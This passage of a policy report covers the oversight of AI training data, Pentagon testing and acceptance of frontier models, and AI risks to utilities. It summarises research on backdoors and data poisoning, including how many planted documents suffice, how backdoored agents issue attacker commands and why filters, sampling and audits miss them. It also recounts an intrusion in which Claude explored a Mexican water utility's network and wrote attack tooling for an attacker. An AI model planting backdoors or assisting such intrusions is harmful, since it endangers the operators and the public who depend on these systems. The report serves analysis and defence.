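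The July bill does fairly well on disclosure by Steinhauser's test. It covers more incidents than any of the three state laws, sets a shorter deadline than California's and allows fines against small developers. State attorneys general could opt in to receive the reports and sue over violations. The bill does worse on whistleblowers. It also fails to make its override of state laws depend on the federal duties surviving in court. If judges struck down those duties as compelled speech, the state laws might stay blocked with nothing to replace them. Congress could prevent this by adding a sentence that ends the override if the duties are struck down.

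## Oversight of training data

The Hawley-Blumenthal bill would let the Energy Secretary demand a model's training data along with its code and weights. A security authority that received this data could look for several kinds of problems, but no single check finds them all.

The hardest problem to find is a backdoor, which is planted misbehaviour that only a certain trigger sets off. Models also sometimes repeat passages from their training data, so a model that a contractor fine-tunes on classified reports could reveal them to someone without clearance. Officials may want developers to leave detailed weapons knowledge out of the data, because users can sometimes get around safeguards added later. Foreign governments can influence the opinions a model expresses by publishing a great deal of text. CAISI found that Kimi K2 Thinking's answers matched Chinese Communist Party talking points far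 more often in Chinese than in English, which is consistent with such influence, though the developer may also have trained the model that way on purpose.

Training data can cause faults even when no one has tampered with it. A model trained on a lender's past decisions also learns any prejudice in them, and an electricity-demand model trained only on data from mild winters will probably underestimate demand in a severe one.

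### How few documents an attacker needs

The best-known experiment on planted documents came from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through each model's training data. Planting 250 documents was enough to poison models of every size, but 100 was too few. For the largest models, the 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of the training tokens. Earlier researchers had assumed that an attacker must control a fixed share of the data, such as 0.1%, which would make large models harder to poison because they learn from more text.

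The planted backdoor only made the model produce gibberish when the trigger appeared. The researchers chose this behaviour partly because they could measure it without training the models further. They did not test whether the backdoor would survive the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant, or whether 250 documents could teach a model anything more complicated. In a smaller experiment, they planted a trigger that made a model switch from English to German, and further training on clean data slowly weakened the effect. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) points out that frontier models are also much larger than any in the study, so the result does not prove that 250 documents could teach one to steal data.

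*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026), by a team that included Anthropic researchers, has since shown that a more dangerous backdoor can survive later training. The team poisoned 0.1% of the data for the first stage of training, aiming to make the models issue a command of the attacker's choice when they saw a trigger. They then used only clean data to turn three small models into agents that type commands into a computer. When the trigger was ordinary text that users might type themselves, the largest agent, with 4 billion parameters, issued the command at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7% of test prompts. With a rare trigger hidden in other material, it did so on 10.5%. Without a trigger it almost never did, and the poisoned models did as well as clean ones on ordinary ability tests.

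But 0.1% of that data was about 500,000 documents. When the researchers cut the number to 2,500, using the rare trigger, the agent issued the command on only 1.4% of prompts. That figure comes from a single training run, and they did not repeat the test with the more effective trigger. So far, a few hundred documents have been enough to plant a crude backdoor, but a reliable, dangerous one has required far more.

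Whether larger models are more vulnerable is unclear. In Hu and colleagues' tests, the success rate rose steeply with size. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, found something closer to the opposite when they planted a preference for one company over its rival. After later training on clean data, a model with 65 million parameters kept about 40% of the effect, and one with 709 million kept less than 15%. The two teams planted different things and trained their models differently. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) adds that a model's sensitivity changes during training, so extending either trend to a model with a trillion parameters would be unwise.

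An attacker also has to get the documents into the training data. Graf and colleagues estimated how often this would work by adding text to other people's web pages. About 3.4% of pages let outsiders add text. The added text survived conversion to plain text 71.9% of the time, and 5.5% of the remaining pages passed the developers' filters. Multiplying these rates gives a success rate of about 0.13%, so an attacker would need roughly 190,000 attempts to get 250 documents through. An automated campaign could make that many attempts, though one so large might attract attention.

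### What each tool would catch

A *provenance record* is the history of each batch of data. It would expose an unidentifiable supplier or an unexplained change, but not text planted on a genuine website, because the record would correctly name the website. Records may be most useful after an attack. If investigators learn that someone planted documents on a certain site in March, a developer with good records can find out which of its models were trained on them.

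*Signed datasets* protect data in storage and on the way to the developer. The publisher runs the file through a hash function, which produces a short fingerprint that would differ if even one character changed. The publisher then signs the fingerprint with a secret key, and anyone who receives the file can check both the fingerprint and the signature. This would also help with datasets of links to web pages, since a page can change after the dataset's compilers have looked at it. A signature cannot show whether the file was clean when the publisher signed it.

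*Summaries of sources* are cheaper but much less detailed. A summary could reveal that a model was trained heavily on one government's state media, or that a lender's records cover only one region. It would almost certainly not reveal a few hundred planted documents.

*Filtering* removes material before training, usually with keyword lists and small models that classify text. Even an imperfect filter may be useful, because a model trained on fewer detailed weapons instructions will probably learn less about weapons. However, a user can supply the missing material in a prompt, and the filter will also remove some legitimate science.

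A filter mostly forces an attacker to plant more documents. If 250 must get through, the attacker needs to plant 2,500 when the filter catches 90% of them and 25,000 when it catches 99%. Hu and colleagues conclude that filters would have to catch nearly every planted document, which is hard when the documents read like ordinary prose. Filters also reject some clean documents. One that wrongly rejected 1% would discard 10 million out of a billion. Even checks on small, specialised datasets can fail. *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) found that a planted bias survived all 11 data-level defences it tested.

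*Inspection of the finished model* can catch a fault whatever its origin. A bank can test a loan model for bias by giving it pairs of applications that differ only in the applicant's neighbourhood. Backdoors are harder to find because the testers do not know the trigger. *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes methods that detect poisoning using a model's internal workings and a small set of clean data, but these require more access than most customers ever get. In Draganov and colleagues' tests, audits sometimes found the planted bias but did worse when it depended on a trigger.

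### What a random sample would find

Inspectors could also read a random *sample* of the data. Suppose that an attacker has planted 250 documents among a billion, and inspectors read 10,000. Each document they pick has a 250 in 1,000,000,000 chance of being planted, so the chance that they see none is

(1 − 250/1,000,000,000)^10,000 ≈ e^−0.0025 ≈ 0.9975.

The chance that the sample contains at least one planted document is therefore about 0.25%. For a 95% chance, inspectors would have to read about 12 million documents. At a minute each, that would take one person about 100 years of full-time work. Inspectors would also have to recognise a planted document when they saw one.

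The result depends heavily on how common the planted documents are. Each row below assumes a sample of 10,000.

| Planted documents | All documents | Expected number in the sample | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 1 billion | 0.0025 | 0.25% |
| 2,500 | 1 billion | 0.025 | 2.5% |
| 1 million | 1 billion | 10 | Over 99.99% |
| 250 | 100,000 | 25 | Over 99.99% |

Sampling training data works well for finding widespread problems, such as propaganda or personal data, but it is likely to miss a small attack on a huge dataset. It works much better on the smaller datasets that companies use for fine-tuning.

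### The rules in force

Europe and California require developers to describe their training data publicly. China requires companies to sample theirs. The United States has voluntary federal guidance.

| Rule | Who it applies to | What it calls for | Sampling of the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Developers of general-purpose models, including open-source ones | A public summary on a standard template | None |
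| California's AB 2013 | Developers of generative AI that Californians can use, including companies that fine-tune models | A public summary covering 12 topics | None |
| China's 2025 standard | Companies offering generative AI to the public | Source records, filtering and regular checks for backdoors | Required, with pass marks |
| US guidance of May 2025 | Nobody is bound | Trusted sources and protection against tampering | Left to the organisation |

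Under the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025), developers name their main public datasets and describe the rest. For data collected from the web, they list the top 10% of domains by amount of content, while smaller companies list the top 5% or the top 1,000 domains. An obscure site that an attacker had filled with planted text would probably not be listed. Developers give the total amount of data only in very broad ranges and reveal little about datasets they have licensed.

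The notice gives several purposes for the summary, including helping copyright holders and people whose personal data a developer has used, but protection against poisoning is not one of them. The AI Office can fine a developer for an inadequate summary but will not check whether the developer used a particular work.

Developers were slow to publish the required summaries of training content. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) found only five summaries by 12 January 2026, and none from many of the major developers. By early August, just after enforcement began, the AI Accountability Lab had counted 39 in *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026).

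California's AB 2013, which covers transparency about generative AI training data, took effect on 1 January 2026. According to Morrison Foerster's *Exploring California’s Generative AI Training Data Transparency Act* (2026), the law's 12 disclosure topics include data sources, intellectual property and personal information, and the state could probably enforce the law under its unfair competition rules.

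Elon Musk's company xAI sued California's attorney general days before the state's training data law took effect. It called the law a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime", according to Bloomberg Law's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025). xAI argues that forcing it to publish the information amounts to taking its property and compelling its speech. In March a federal judge refused to suspend the law during the case, criticising xAI for relying on "generalizations and hypotheticals", according to Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026). The appeals court heard the case on 18 November but had not published a decision ten days later, according to Popular AI's *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (2026).

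The ruling could affect any federal law that requires developers to publish facts about their training data. A law that instead required them to keep records and show them confidentially to an inspector would be less vulnerable to the trade secrets argument, but it could still be challenged on free speech grounds.

The Standardization Administration of China's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025) supports the filing procedure for public chatbots and took effect in November 2025. A company must sample each source before and after collecting from it, and reject the source if more than 5% of the content is "illegal and unhealthy". When it buys data, it needs a contract and evidence of the data's origin and quality. For data the company collects itself, assessors check at least 1,000 items for records such as the time and source of collection.

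Assessors then check at least 4,000 random items of each type of data, such as text or images, and at least 96% must be acceptable. Software checks at least another 10% of the data, of which at least 98% must be acceptable. If the billion documents in the earlier example were a Chinese company's text data, the 4,000 items would have about a 0.1% chance of including one of the 250 planted documents. The software would check about 25 of them, but it uses keywords and classifiers to look for forbidden content, which a planted document need not contain. The data could also pass the software check with up to 2 million unacceptable documents among the 100 million checked.

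Many of the listed risks are political, but the standard goes further on security than the European and Californian rules, because companies must regularly inspect their models for backdoors and deal with any they find. In *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025), the translators at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology question how enforceable the stricter parts are, citing fierce competition and the speed at which Chinese companies update their models.

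The US federal guidance is the only one of the four documents written mainly to protect AI systems from bad data. The NSA, CISA and the FBI issued it with agencies from Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NSA Issues Cybersecurity Guidance and Best Practices for AI Systems* (2025). ADMIN Magazine's *NSA Releases New Guidance for AI Data Security* lists the three risks it covers, which are weaknesses in the data supply chain, maliciously altered data, and drift. Drift is a gradual change in the data a system receives, so that it no longer resembles the training data, as would happen to a forecasting system trained before electric cars became common. Defence companies and infrastructure operators are only "encouraged" to review the guidance, in the words of CISA's *New Best Practices Guide for Securing AI Data Released* (2025), and nobody checks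 whether they follow it.

### Objections

The sampling example supports the objection that these datasets are too big to inspect. Size is a much weaker reason not to keep records, because a developer's software can record each document's source and date when collecting it. Reconstructing records for data collected years ago would be harder, so a law could reasonably apply only to new data.

Developers also regard their choice of data as a trade secret. xAI argued in its lawsuit that datasets are "valuable precisely because they are not public". CAIDP's *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)* (2026), a page from a group that supports the law, objects that xAI is claiming secrecy for personal data and copyrighted works that it obtained from others. xAI has a point about the mix of data, since a competitor could learn a lot from how much code or medical text went into a good model. Europe's template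 does not require developers to disclose the exact mix, and a security inspector could examine the mix without publishing it.

Copyright makes developers more reluctant to list their sources in detail, because the list could become evidence in a lawsuit. California is considering another bill, AB 412, that would make developers identify the copyrighted works they used. Techdirt's *California’s AB 412 Still Demands AI Developers Do The Impossible* (2026) argues that this information often does not exist. A security record would avoid that problem because it would need the source of each document but not the copyright owner, though the risk of lawsuits would remain. Congress could bar the use of security records in copyright cases. Developers would then probably keep fuller records, but authors would lose evidence that their work was used.

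Training on other models' output is harder to oversee. If a developer uses a million answers from another company's model, its records may be accurate but give only that model's name. Europe's template requires little more than the name if the other model is on the market. Such data can also pass on what the first model learned. When Graf and colleagues had a model rewrite poisoned web text, the rewriting removed crude attacks such as gibberish but preserved about two-thirds of the planted claims.

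### Where to spend the effort

For a large general-purpose model, checking behaviour gives more assurance for the effort than inspecting training data, provided the checks continue after release. Tests before release are unlikely to include the trigger for a backdoor. But an agent with a backdoor has to act before it can cause damage, whatever the trigger. Hu and colleagues therefore recommend limiting what agents can access, screening their commands and asking a person to approve the risky ones. These controls also help against jailbreaks, planted instructions and unintended errors. They are weaker when the harm is in what the model writes, such as a slanted intelligence summary or a program with a subtle flaw.

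Checking data is the better use of time when the dataset is small and the buyer controls it. If a bank fine-tunes a model on 50,000 of its own records, one person could read them all in about five months, at a minute each, and would probably find errors unrelated to an attack. For the huge datasets behind frontier models, the most useful legal duty would be to keep provenance records and signatures, so that investigators can trace a problem after someone notices it.

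## Testing and accepting AI models for defence

The Pentagon buys frontier models, tests them and decides what its staff may do with them. Congress has not set a test standard that a general-purpose model must meet before the armed forces use it. Most of the checks come from the Pentagon's own policies, which its leaders can change or waive. Since January 2026, those leaders have told their staff to put speed first.

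### From public release to a classified network

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Anthropic's model, Claude, since 2024. A lawsuit between the company and the Pentagon has made much of that history public, so Claude is a good example of how a commercial model reaches military users. The steps below can overlap or come in a different order.

| Step | Who is mainly responsible | Main question | How officials can shorten or avoid it |
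|---|---|---|---|
| Contract | The Chief Digital and AI Office (CDAO) or another buying office | What may the military do with the model, and at what price? | Get the model through a company that already has a contract |
| Clearance of the developer | Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency | Can the company handle secrets? | Have a cleared partner host the model |
| Security authorisation | The official in charge of the network | Will the system protect its data? | Accept an authorisation that another office has granted |
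| Acceptance testing | The buying office and the CDAO, plus the independent test office for major weapons | Does the model do the job? | Waive any test that no statute requires |
| Approval for a task | The commander or programme office, plus senior officials for autonomous weapons | Should the model do this job? | Waive the senior review in an urgent case |
| Monitoring | The unit using the model and the CDAO | Does it still work? | Collect little information about failures |

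According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the Pentagon began using Claude Gov, a version of Claude for national-security customers, in March 2025 through the platforms of Anthropic's partners. Four months later, the Pentagon reached its own agreement with Anthropic, worth up to $200 million over two years.

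Anthropic went through 18 months of vetting to get a Top Secret clearance for its facilities. In June 2025 Claude was also authorised for cloud systems holding unclassified and controlled unclassified information. Secret information needs a higher authorisation, Impact Level 6. Vincent (2026) reported in *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight* that eight other companies, including OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and SpaceX, agreed in May 2026 to put their AI on classified networks.

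These authorisations cover people, buildings and computers, so the official who signs one learns little about whether the model gives correct answers. Acceptance testing has to check that, and testers have to examine the version that the military will use. The public version of Claude can sometimes block harmful activity as it happens, whereas Claude Gov only records a risk score for each prompt. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, a civilian agency, had the opposite problem when the public version it was using refused some of its requests.

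The test cases also have to resemble those the model will encounter in use. Suppose an intelligence unit wants a model to find 10 missile launchers among 10,000 vehicles. The model recognises 90% of launchers and wrongly flags 1% of other vehicles. It will find 9 launchers and raise about 100 false alarms, so only about 8% of its alerts will be correct. If the testers had used equal numbers of launchers and other vehicles, about 99% of the alerts would have been correct, and the model would have looked ready for use.

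Monitoring falls mainly to the Pentagon because Anthropic, the developer, has no access to Claude Gov's risk scores and cannot directly see how the military uses the model. The engineers most likely to recognise a fault may therefore never hear about it unless someone with clearance reports it.

### The 30-day target

The Department of War (2026) set out its current approach in an AI strategy memorandum that Secretary Pete Hegseth signed on 9 January. Hegseth told the CDAO to get the latest models to the military within 30 days of public release, and made this a primary criterion for buying models. A supplier that needs 60 days to prepare a secure version could lose a contract to a faster competitor with a less reliable model.

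If a developer releases a model on 1 March, the CDAO has until 31 March to get it authorised, tested and connected. AISI needed five months to build its hardest test network, so military testers would have to rely mostly on tests they already had. They could start earlier, during the voluntary review under Trump's June order, when the NSA, which is part of the Pentagon, may already have the model. But that review concerns the model's ability to attack computer systems, and a developer might object if the NSA used its access for other purposes.

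Hegseth lists test and evaluation among the possible "blockers" to rapid fielding, along with security authorisations and contracting. The Under Secretary for Research and Engineering set up a Barrier Removal Board, which meets monthly and can waive any requirement not set by statute. Hegseth writes that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Future funding is to depend mainly on how much a system is used and how it affects missions. The memorandum does not require an error rate, though one could count as part of a system's effect on missions.

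Quick updates can improve safety by replacing a model with one that has fewer faults. In AISI's simulated scenarios, for example, Mythos 5.1 attacked outsiders far less often than its predecessor, Mythos 5. A military that took a year to approve each new model would have been left with Mythos 5. But the next update could just as easily be less safe, and the Pentagon would need to test it to find out.

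### Autonomous weapons

The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, last revised in 2023, has stricter rules for autonomous weapons. It defines these as weapons that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further action by an operator. Commanders and operators must be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and the weapon must go through realistic testing.

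Senior officials normally review such a weapon twice, once before development begins and again before it enters service. The Under Secretary for Policy and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews. The Under Secretary for Research and Engineering joins them for the first, and the Under Secretary for Acquisition and Sustainment for the second. The Deputy Secretary can waive the reviews for urgent military need. Some defensive systems are exempt, such as supervised guns that shoot down missiles approaching a ship.

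A language model that recommends targets to an officer would normally fall outside these reviews, because the officer still decides whether to attack. But an officer who has ten seconds to check each recommendation may have little real control over that decision. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) notes that the directive's central phrase has never had a clear definition.

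The directive is also only a policy. Hegseth told the CDAO to align existing AI guidance with his strategy, and the Barrier Removal Board's power appears to cover parts of the directive. Congress could protect the reviews from the board by writing them into law.

### What Congress has required so far

The National Defense Authorization Act is the yearly law that sets military policy. The fiscal 2026 act, signed in December 2025, required the Pentagon to write a security policy for AI that covers threats such as tampering and planted instructions. It also called for security requirements for AI contractors, which the Pentagon would build into its procurement rules.

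The act created a team to assess AI models across the department. The team had to be in place by June 2026, has until June 2027 to produce a standard assessment method, and is supposed to assess the major systems by January 2028. A model released in December 2026 could meet Hegseth's 30-day target in January 2027, five months before the method is due.

The Senate Armed Services Committee went further in its June 2026 draft of the fiscal 2027 act. The Arms Control Association reported that the draft would write the directive's review process into law, with criteria for testing. The draft would require that operators be able to supervise a system, intervene and take manual control, and that the system record how it selected targets. It would also create a repository of failures and near misses, and ban using AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon.

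The House passed its own version of the defence authorization act on 22 July. On 8 December the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released negotiated text, and the House published a version the same day. Aviation Week's headline, *NDAA Proposal Authorizes $1.15T Top Line, Differences Remain* (2026), indicates that the two chambers had not settled everything, and the act was not yet law. The research and testing part of the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) has sections on regional test hubs, a shared repository for testing and an alternative testing route for some programmes. It also has a pilot programme for tools that automatically check the security of data in AI systems.

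A separate bill from Senators Jim Banks and Kirsten Gillibrand would require regular reports from companies with Pentagon AI deals worth $100 million or more. Vincent reports that they would have to disclose who has access to their model weights, past evasions of safeguards and unprompted actions by a model. They would have to report serious security incidents, such as stolen weights, within 72 hours, and worrying behaviour by a model within seven days of finding it to be material. They would also have to certify at least every 90 days that their information was still accurate. The Pentagon would learn far more than it does under the state transparency laws, because companies would have to report a model's worrying behaviour even if it had injured no one. But the bill sets no standard for what the Pentagon should do with such a report.

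### Who is left to do the testing

Congress created the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation in 1983 because it did not trust the armed services to judge their own weapons. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut its staff from 94 to 46 and ended its contractor support. He said the office duplicated work done elsewhere and the cuts would save more than $300 million a year. The services still have their own test agencies, but fewer outsiders now check whether a service has been too lenient in testing a system it wants.

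The Arms Control Association found that the Pentagon's 2027 budget request would cut the office's funding by another two-thirds. The Senate committee's draft would make the same office responsible for showing that military AI works "in realistic operational environments against adaptive adversaries". Having lost half its staff, the office would struggle to test weapons programmes that take years, let alone models that change every few months.

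In 2023, before the cuts, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that the Pentagon had no department-wide guidance for acquiring AI. The assessment method due in June 2027 would help if the department has enough testers to apply it.

### The dispute with Anthropic

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon and Anthropic discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a platform meant to give about three million military and civilian staff access to commercial models. The Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept its bans on using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare and for mass surveillance of Americans.

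In the California court's account, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably, and that surveillance law did not account for what AI makes possible. Hegseth called these concerns understandable, but said that other suppliers had never raised them and would never hold a veto over the department. At a meeting on 24 February 2026 he gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would declare the company a supply-chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without restrictions.

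Anthropic refused. On 27 February Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced that defence contractors could no longer do business with the company. The Pentagon then gave its staff 180 days, until 2 September, to remove Anthropic's products.

The Pentagon relied on two laws that let it exclude suppliers who might sabotage or spy on its systems. Anthropic had to bring two cases because a different court hears challenges under each law, according to its appeal brief (Anthropic, 2026). The blog Notice & Comment describes the law at issue in the Washington case as rarely used.

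| | Case in California | Case in Washington |
|---|---|---|
| Law that the Pentagon used | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
| Ruling | Unlawful, 27 August 2026 | Lawful, by two votes to one, 25 September 2026 |
| Finding on the risk | The Pentagon had no articulable basis to think Anthropic would sabotage Claude | The Pentagon reasonably feared that Anthropic might alter Claude to stop it doing authorised work |

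The California judge found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its public criticism. The government gave its entire rationale in a four-page memorandum. By the time of the ruling, the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other model whose workings are opaque, and neither side disputed that Anthropic had no backdoor access to the model once the military had installed it. The government's only remaining argument was that it could not trust the company.

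The Washington court gave the Pentagon much more latitude. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the majority's view that the department had "ample support" for seeing a national-security risk in Claude. The concern was that a company that controls a model's training could in principle teach future versions to refuse certain missions, and the Pentagon might not notice until it needed the model. The same risk applies to every supplier of frontier models.

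The government's account of the exclusion fits poorly with a fear of sabotage. In the California case, Justice Department lawyers said the designation at issue would not stop a contractor from using Claude to write software for a national-security system, according to *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"*, by the law firm Wiley. Yet a saboteur could hide a flaw in that software. The government was also discussing work with Anthropic on Mythos in several sensitive areas.

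For now, the Washington ruling lets the Pentagon keep Claude out of its systems and bar its use in defence work (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (quoted in Bot Mutiny, 2026, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*). The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse predicted that it would grant the rehearing because it has reversed pro-government rulings in three major cases since 2018 (Morse, 2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*).

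### Who sets the safety conditions

The Pentagon has a strong argument that a private company should not decide how a democracy fights. Voters can remove a president but not a supplier's chief executive, and a commander cannot rely on a tool whose maker might object to the next operation. Anthropic accepted much of this. It said that the Pentagon makes military decisions, and it offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. Anthropic also had no technical means of enforcing its restrictions.

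But "any lawful use" can include uses the model is bad at. No law bans autonomous weapons outright, so a model that often misidentifies targets could still be used lawfully. An independent tester could have checked Amodei's claim about reliability, for example by running Claude through thousands of simulated engagements, but the dispute was about contract terms and trust instead.

The conflict of interest is clearest in the office of Emil Michael, the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering, who negotiated with Anthropic and called the company a risk in a memorandum. His position also puts him in charge of the board that can waive testing requirements. An official under pressure to field AI quickly is badly placed to judge a supplier's warning that its product is not ready.

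Other suppliers will have noticed what happened, so a company that finds a serious weakness in its model now has a commercial reason to report it quietly or in vaguer terms. The Pentagon could reduce this problem by promising not to penalise suppliers for technical warnings and having testers who are not involved in purchasing examine those warnings.

Two proposals would give some of the power to other bodies. Americans for Responsible Innovation wants large developers to pass a federal security review to remain eligible for government contracts. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), as the Commerce Department's testing centre was then called, would lead the work on the requirements. index.vn reports that the review would apply to companies that spend at least $100 million a year on computing to train frontier models, or earn at least $500 million a year from AI. Companies that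 did not want government business could ignore it. Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, prefers a review agency set up by statute, with its own funding and protection against industry capture. Either body could test for dangerous abilities, but the Pentagon would still have to test how well a model performs military tasks, such as distinguishing a missile launcher from a lorry.

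### Bans on Chinese models

The government has mostly excluded Chinese models instead of testing them. The US Navy told its personnel in January 2025 not to use DeepSeek. The fiscal 2026 act then required the whole Pentagon to remove and block AI made by DeepSeek or its backer, the hedge fund High-Flyer, from its systems. It also barred contractors from using such AI on Pentagon contracts, with some exceptions. Representative Gottheimer's China FIREWALL Act would bar all federal agencies from buying or using Chinese open-weight models on government systems, according to Mills.

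The case for a ban is strongest for DeepSeek's app, which sends users' questions to servers in China. An open-weight model running on an isolated American computer sends nothing abroad. The remaining worries are that its developer may have planted a backdoor, which testers would probably miss, and that its safeguards may be weak, as NIST found with an earlier DeepSeek model.

A ban by country of origin is easy to administer and does not depend on finding a backdoor. It is harder to apply when an American company fine-tunes Qwen, Alibaba's open model, and sells the result under its own name, because the buyer would need provenance records to know where the model came from. A ban also does not assess the quality of the American models that remain, and officials could wrongly assume that a model has passed testing because it comes from an approved country.

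### Liability when a model fails

Some advocates of compulsory testing argue that the law requires nobody to pay damages when military AI fails. An ordinary manufacturer has a reason to test its products because injured people can sue. Under the *Feres* doctrine, named after a 1950 Supreme Court case, American service members cannot sue their government for injuries connected with their service. Foreign civilians injured abroad by a mistaken strike also have almost no claim against the US government in American courts.

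Contractors have a separate protection from *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), in which the family of a drowned Marine pilot sued a helicopter manufacturer. A contractor escapes liability for a design defect if:

- the government approved reasonably precise specifications;
- the equipment met them;
- the contractor warned the government of dangers that it knew about and the government did not.

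This protects makers of commercial AI models less than claimed. The Supreme Court gave the example of an official who orders stock helicopters by model number. The government did not choose the design of the escape hatches, so the manufacturer would not be protected if they were defective. A standard language model is much like a stock helicopter, since nobody in government specified how it should respond to an ambiguous radar report. The maker of a model customised for the Pentagon, with detailed requirements and tests, would have a stronger claim to the legal defence.

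The duty to warn gives suppliers a legal reason to disclose faults despite commercial pressure to stay quiet. The government can also bring claims against suppliers that lie about their testing. A lawsuit would still be difficult, because the evidence might be classified, an officer may have approved the model's recommendation, and courts have disagreed about whether contractors working alongside troops in combat deserve wider protection. Fear of lawsuits is therefore only a weak substitute for testing in defence.

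### Lives lost to delay and to error

Slow procurement can kill people. In 2005 Marines in Iraq urgently requested trucks built to survive roadside bombs, but the Pentagon did not buy them in large numbers until 2007. The trucks were late mainly because officials were slow to buy them, and shorter tests would not have helped much. In its *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027*, the Senate Appropriations Committee still complains of a "lagging pace" in buying new technology. Annett and Giordano, in *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power*, note Michael's view that the military has long made too little use of AI.

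Unreliable systems have also killed people. In the 2003 Iraq war, American Patriot batteries mistook a British Tornado and an American F/A-18 for missiles and shot them down, killing three aviators. The battery crews had little time to question the system's output.

A calculation shows when waiting is worthwhile. Suppose a base faces 10 drone attacks a day, and its current warning software misses 4% of them. A new model should miss 2%, but it may have a fault that makes it miss 20%. A 30-day test would reveal the fault. The table gives the expected number of missed attacks over those 30 days.

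| Choice | If the new model is sound | If it is faulty |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the old software while testing | 12 | 12 |
| Use the new model at once, and notice a fault only after 30 days | 6 | 60 |
| Use the new model at once, and switch back after 3 days if it is faulty | 6 | about 17 |

If nobody would notice the fault for a month, using the model at once is better only when the chance of a fault is below about 11%. That threshold rises to about 56% if the base can detect the fault and switch back within three days. Good monitoring and a working replacement can therefore justify much faster adoption.

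This works because the base soon learns about an attack that the software missed. But an intelligence analyst may never learn that a model left out an important report, and a commander cannot take back a strike on the wrong building. Hegseth's 30 days are reasonable for drafting, translation and maintenance paperwork, where staff can correct mistakes. For choosing targets, the Pentagon should finish realistic tests first, however long they take, unless waiting would clearly expose troops to greater danger.

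## AI models in power, water and other critical infrastructure

AI can endanger a power station or waterworks in two ways. An attacker can use a model to break into the controls, or the operator can install a model that makes mistakes or that someone manipulates. Pre-deployment testing by the developer helps mainly against attackers. How an installed model behaves depends on the pumps, sensors and staff around it, so the operator's acceptance testing is the main way to address the second danger. Proposals often merge the two dangers, but a law could require every developer to test for hacking skill and still let a utility connect a model to its valves without testing it first.

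### How industrial control differs from office computing

Operational technology controls industrial equipment. Its basic unit is the programmable logic controller (PLC), a small, rugged computer that reads sensors and switches pumps, valves or circuit breakers. A wrong command from a PLC can flood a building or wreck a motor, and staff cannot undo that damage by restarting software and restoring files, as they can when an office program fails.

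Many controllers stay in service for decades and do not store data in a standard format, which makes it hard to connect a new model to them. Some processes also need a response within a fraction of a second, and a model on a distant server may be too slow or lose its connection.

To keep people safe, engineers back up the controller with safeguards that work independently of it. A relief valve opens when the pressure gets too high, whatever command the controller has sent, and a separate safety controller with its own sensors can shut a machine down.

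Operators have few chances to test on the live system because customers need water and electricity all day. As Sabin (2026) points out in *AI is getting better at hacking power and water systems*, industrial networks can also react badly to unexpected traffic, so even a failed attack could interrupt service. A careless test could interrupt service for the same reason.

### Attacks with and without AI

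The best-documented AI-assisted attack on a utility took place in Monterrey, Mexico, in January 2026. An unknown attacker broke into the office network of the city's water and drainage utility and told Claude to explore it. The industrial security firm Dragos analysed more than 350 files from the intrusion. Its *AI in the Breach* reports that Claude identified one server as a gateway to the industrial controls, although the attacker had shown no earlier interest in them. Claude then studied the supplier's manuals, compiled lists of likely passwords and tried them automatically. None worked, and Dragos found no sign that the attacker reached the controls.

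Claude also wrote the attacker a 17,000-line program with 49 modules, all based on publicly known techniques. Dragos concluded that AI had saved the attacker time and removed the need to understand industrial systems, but had provided no new way of damaging them.

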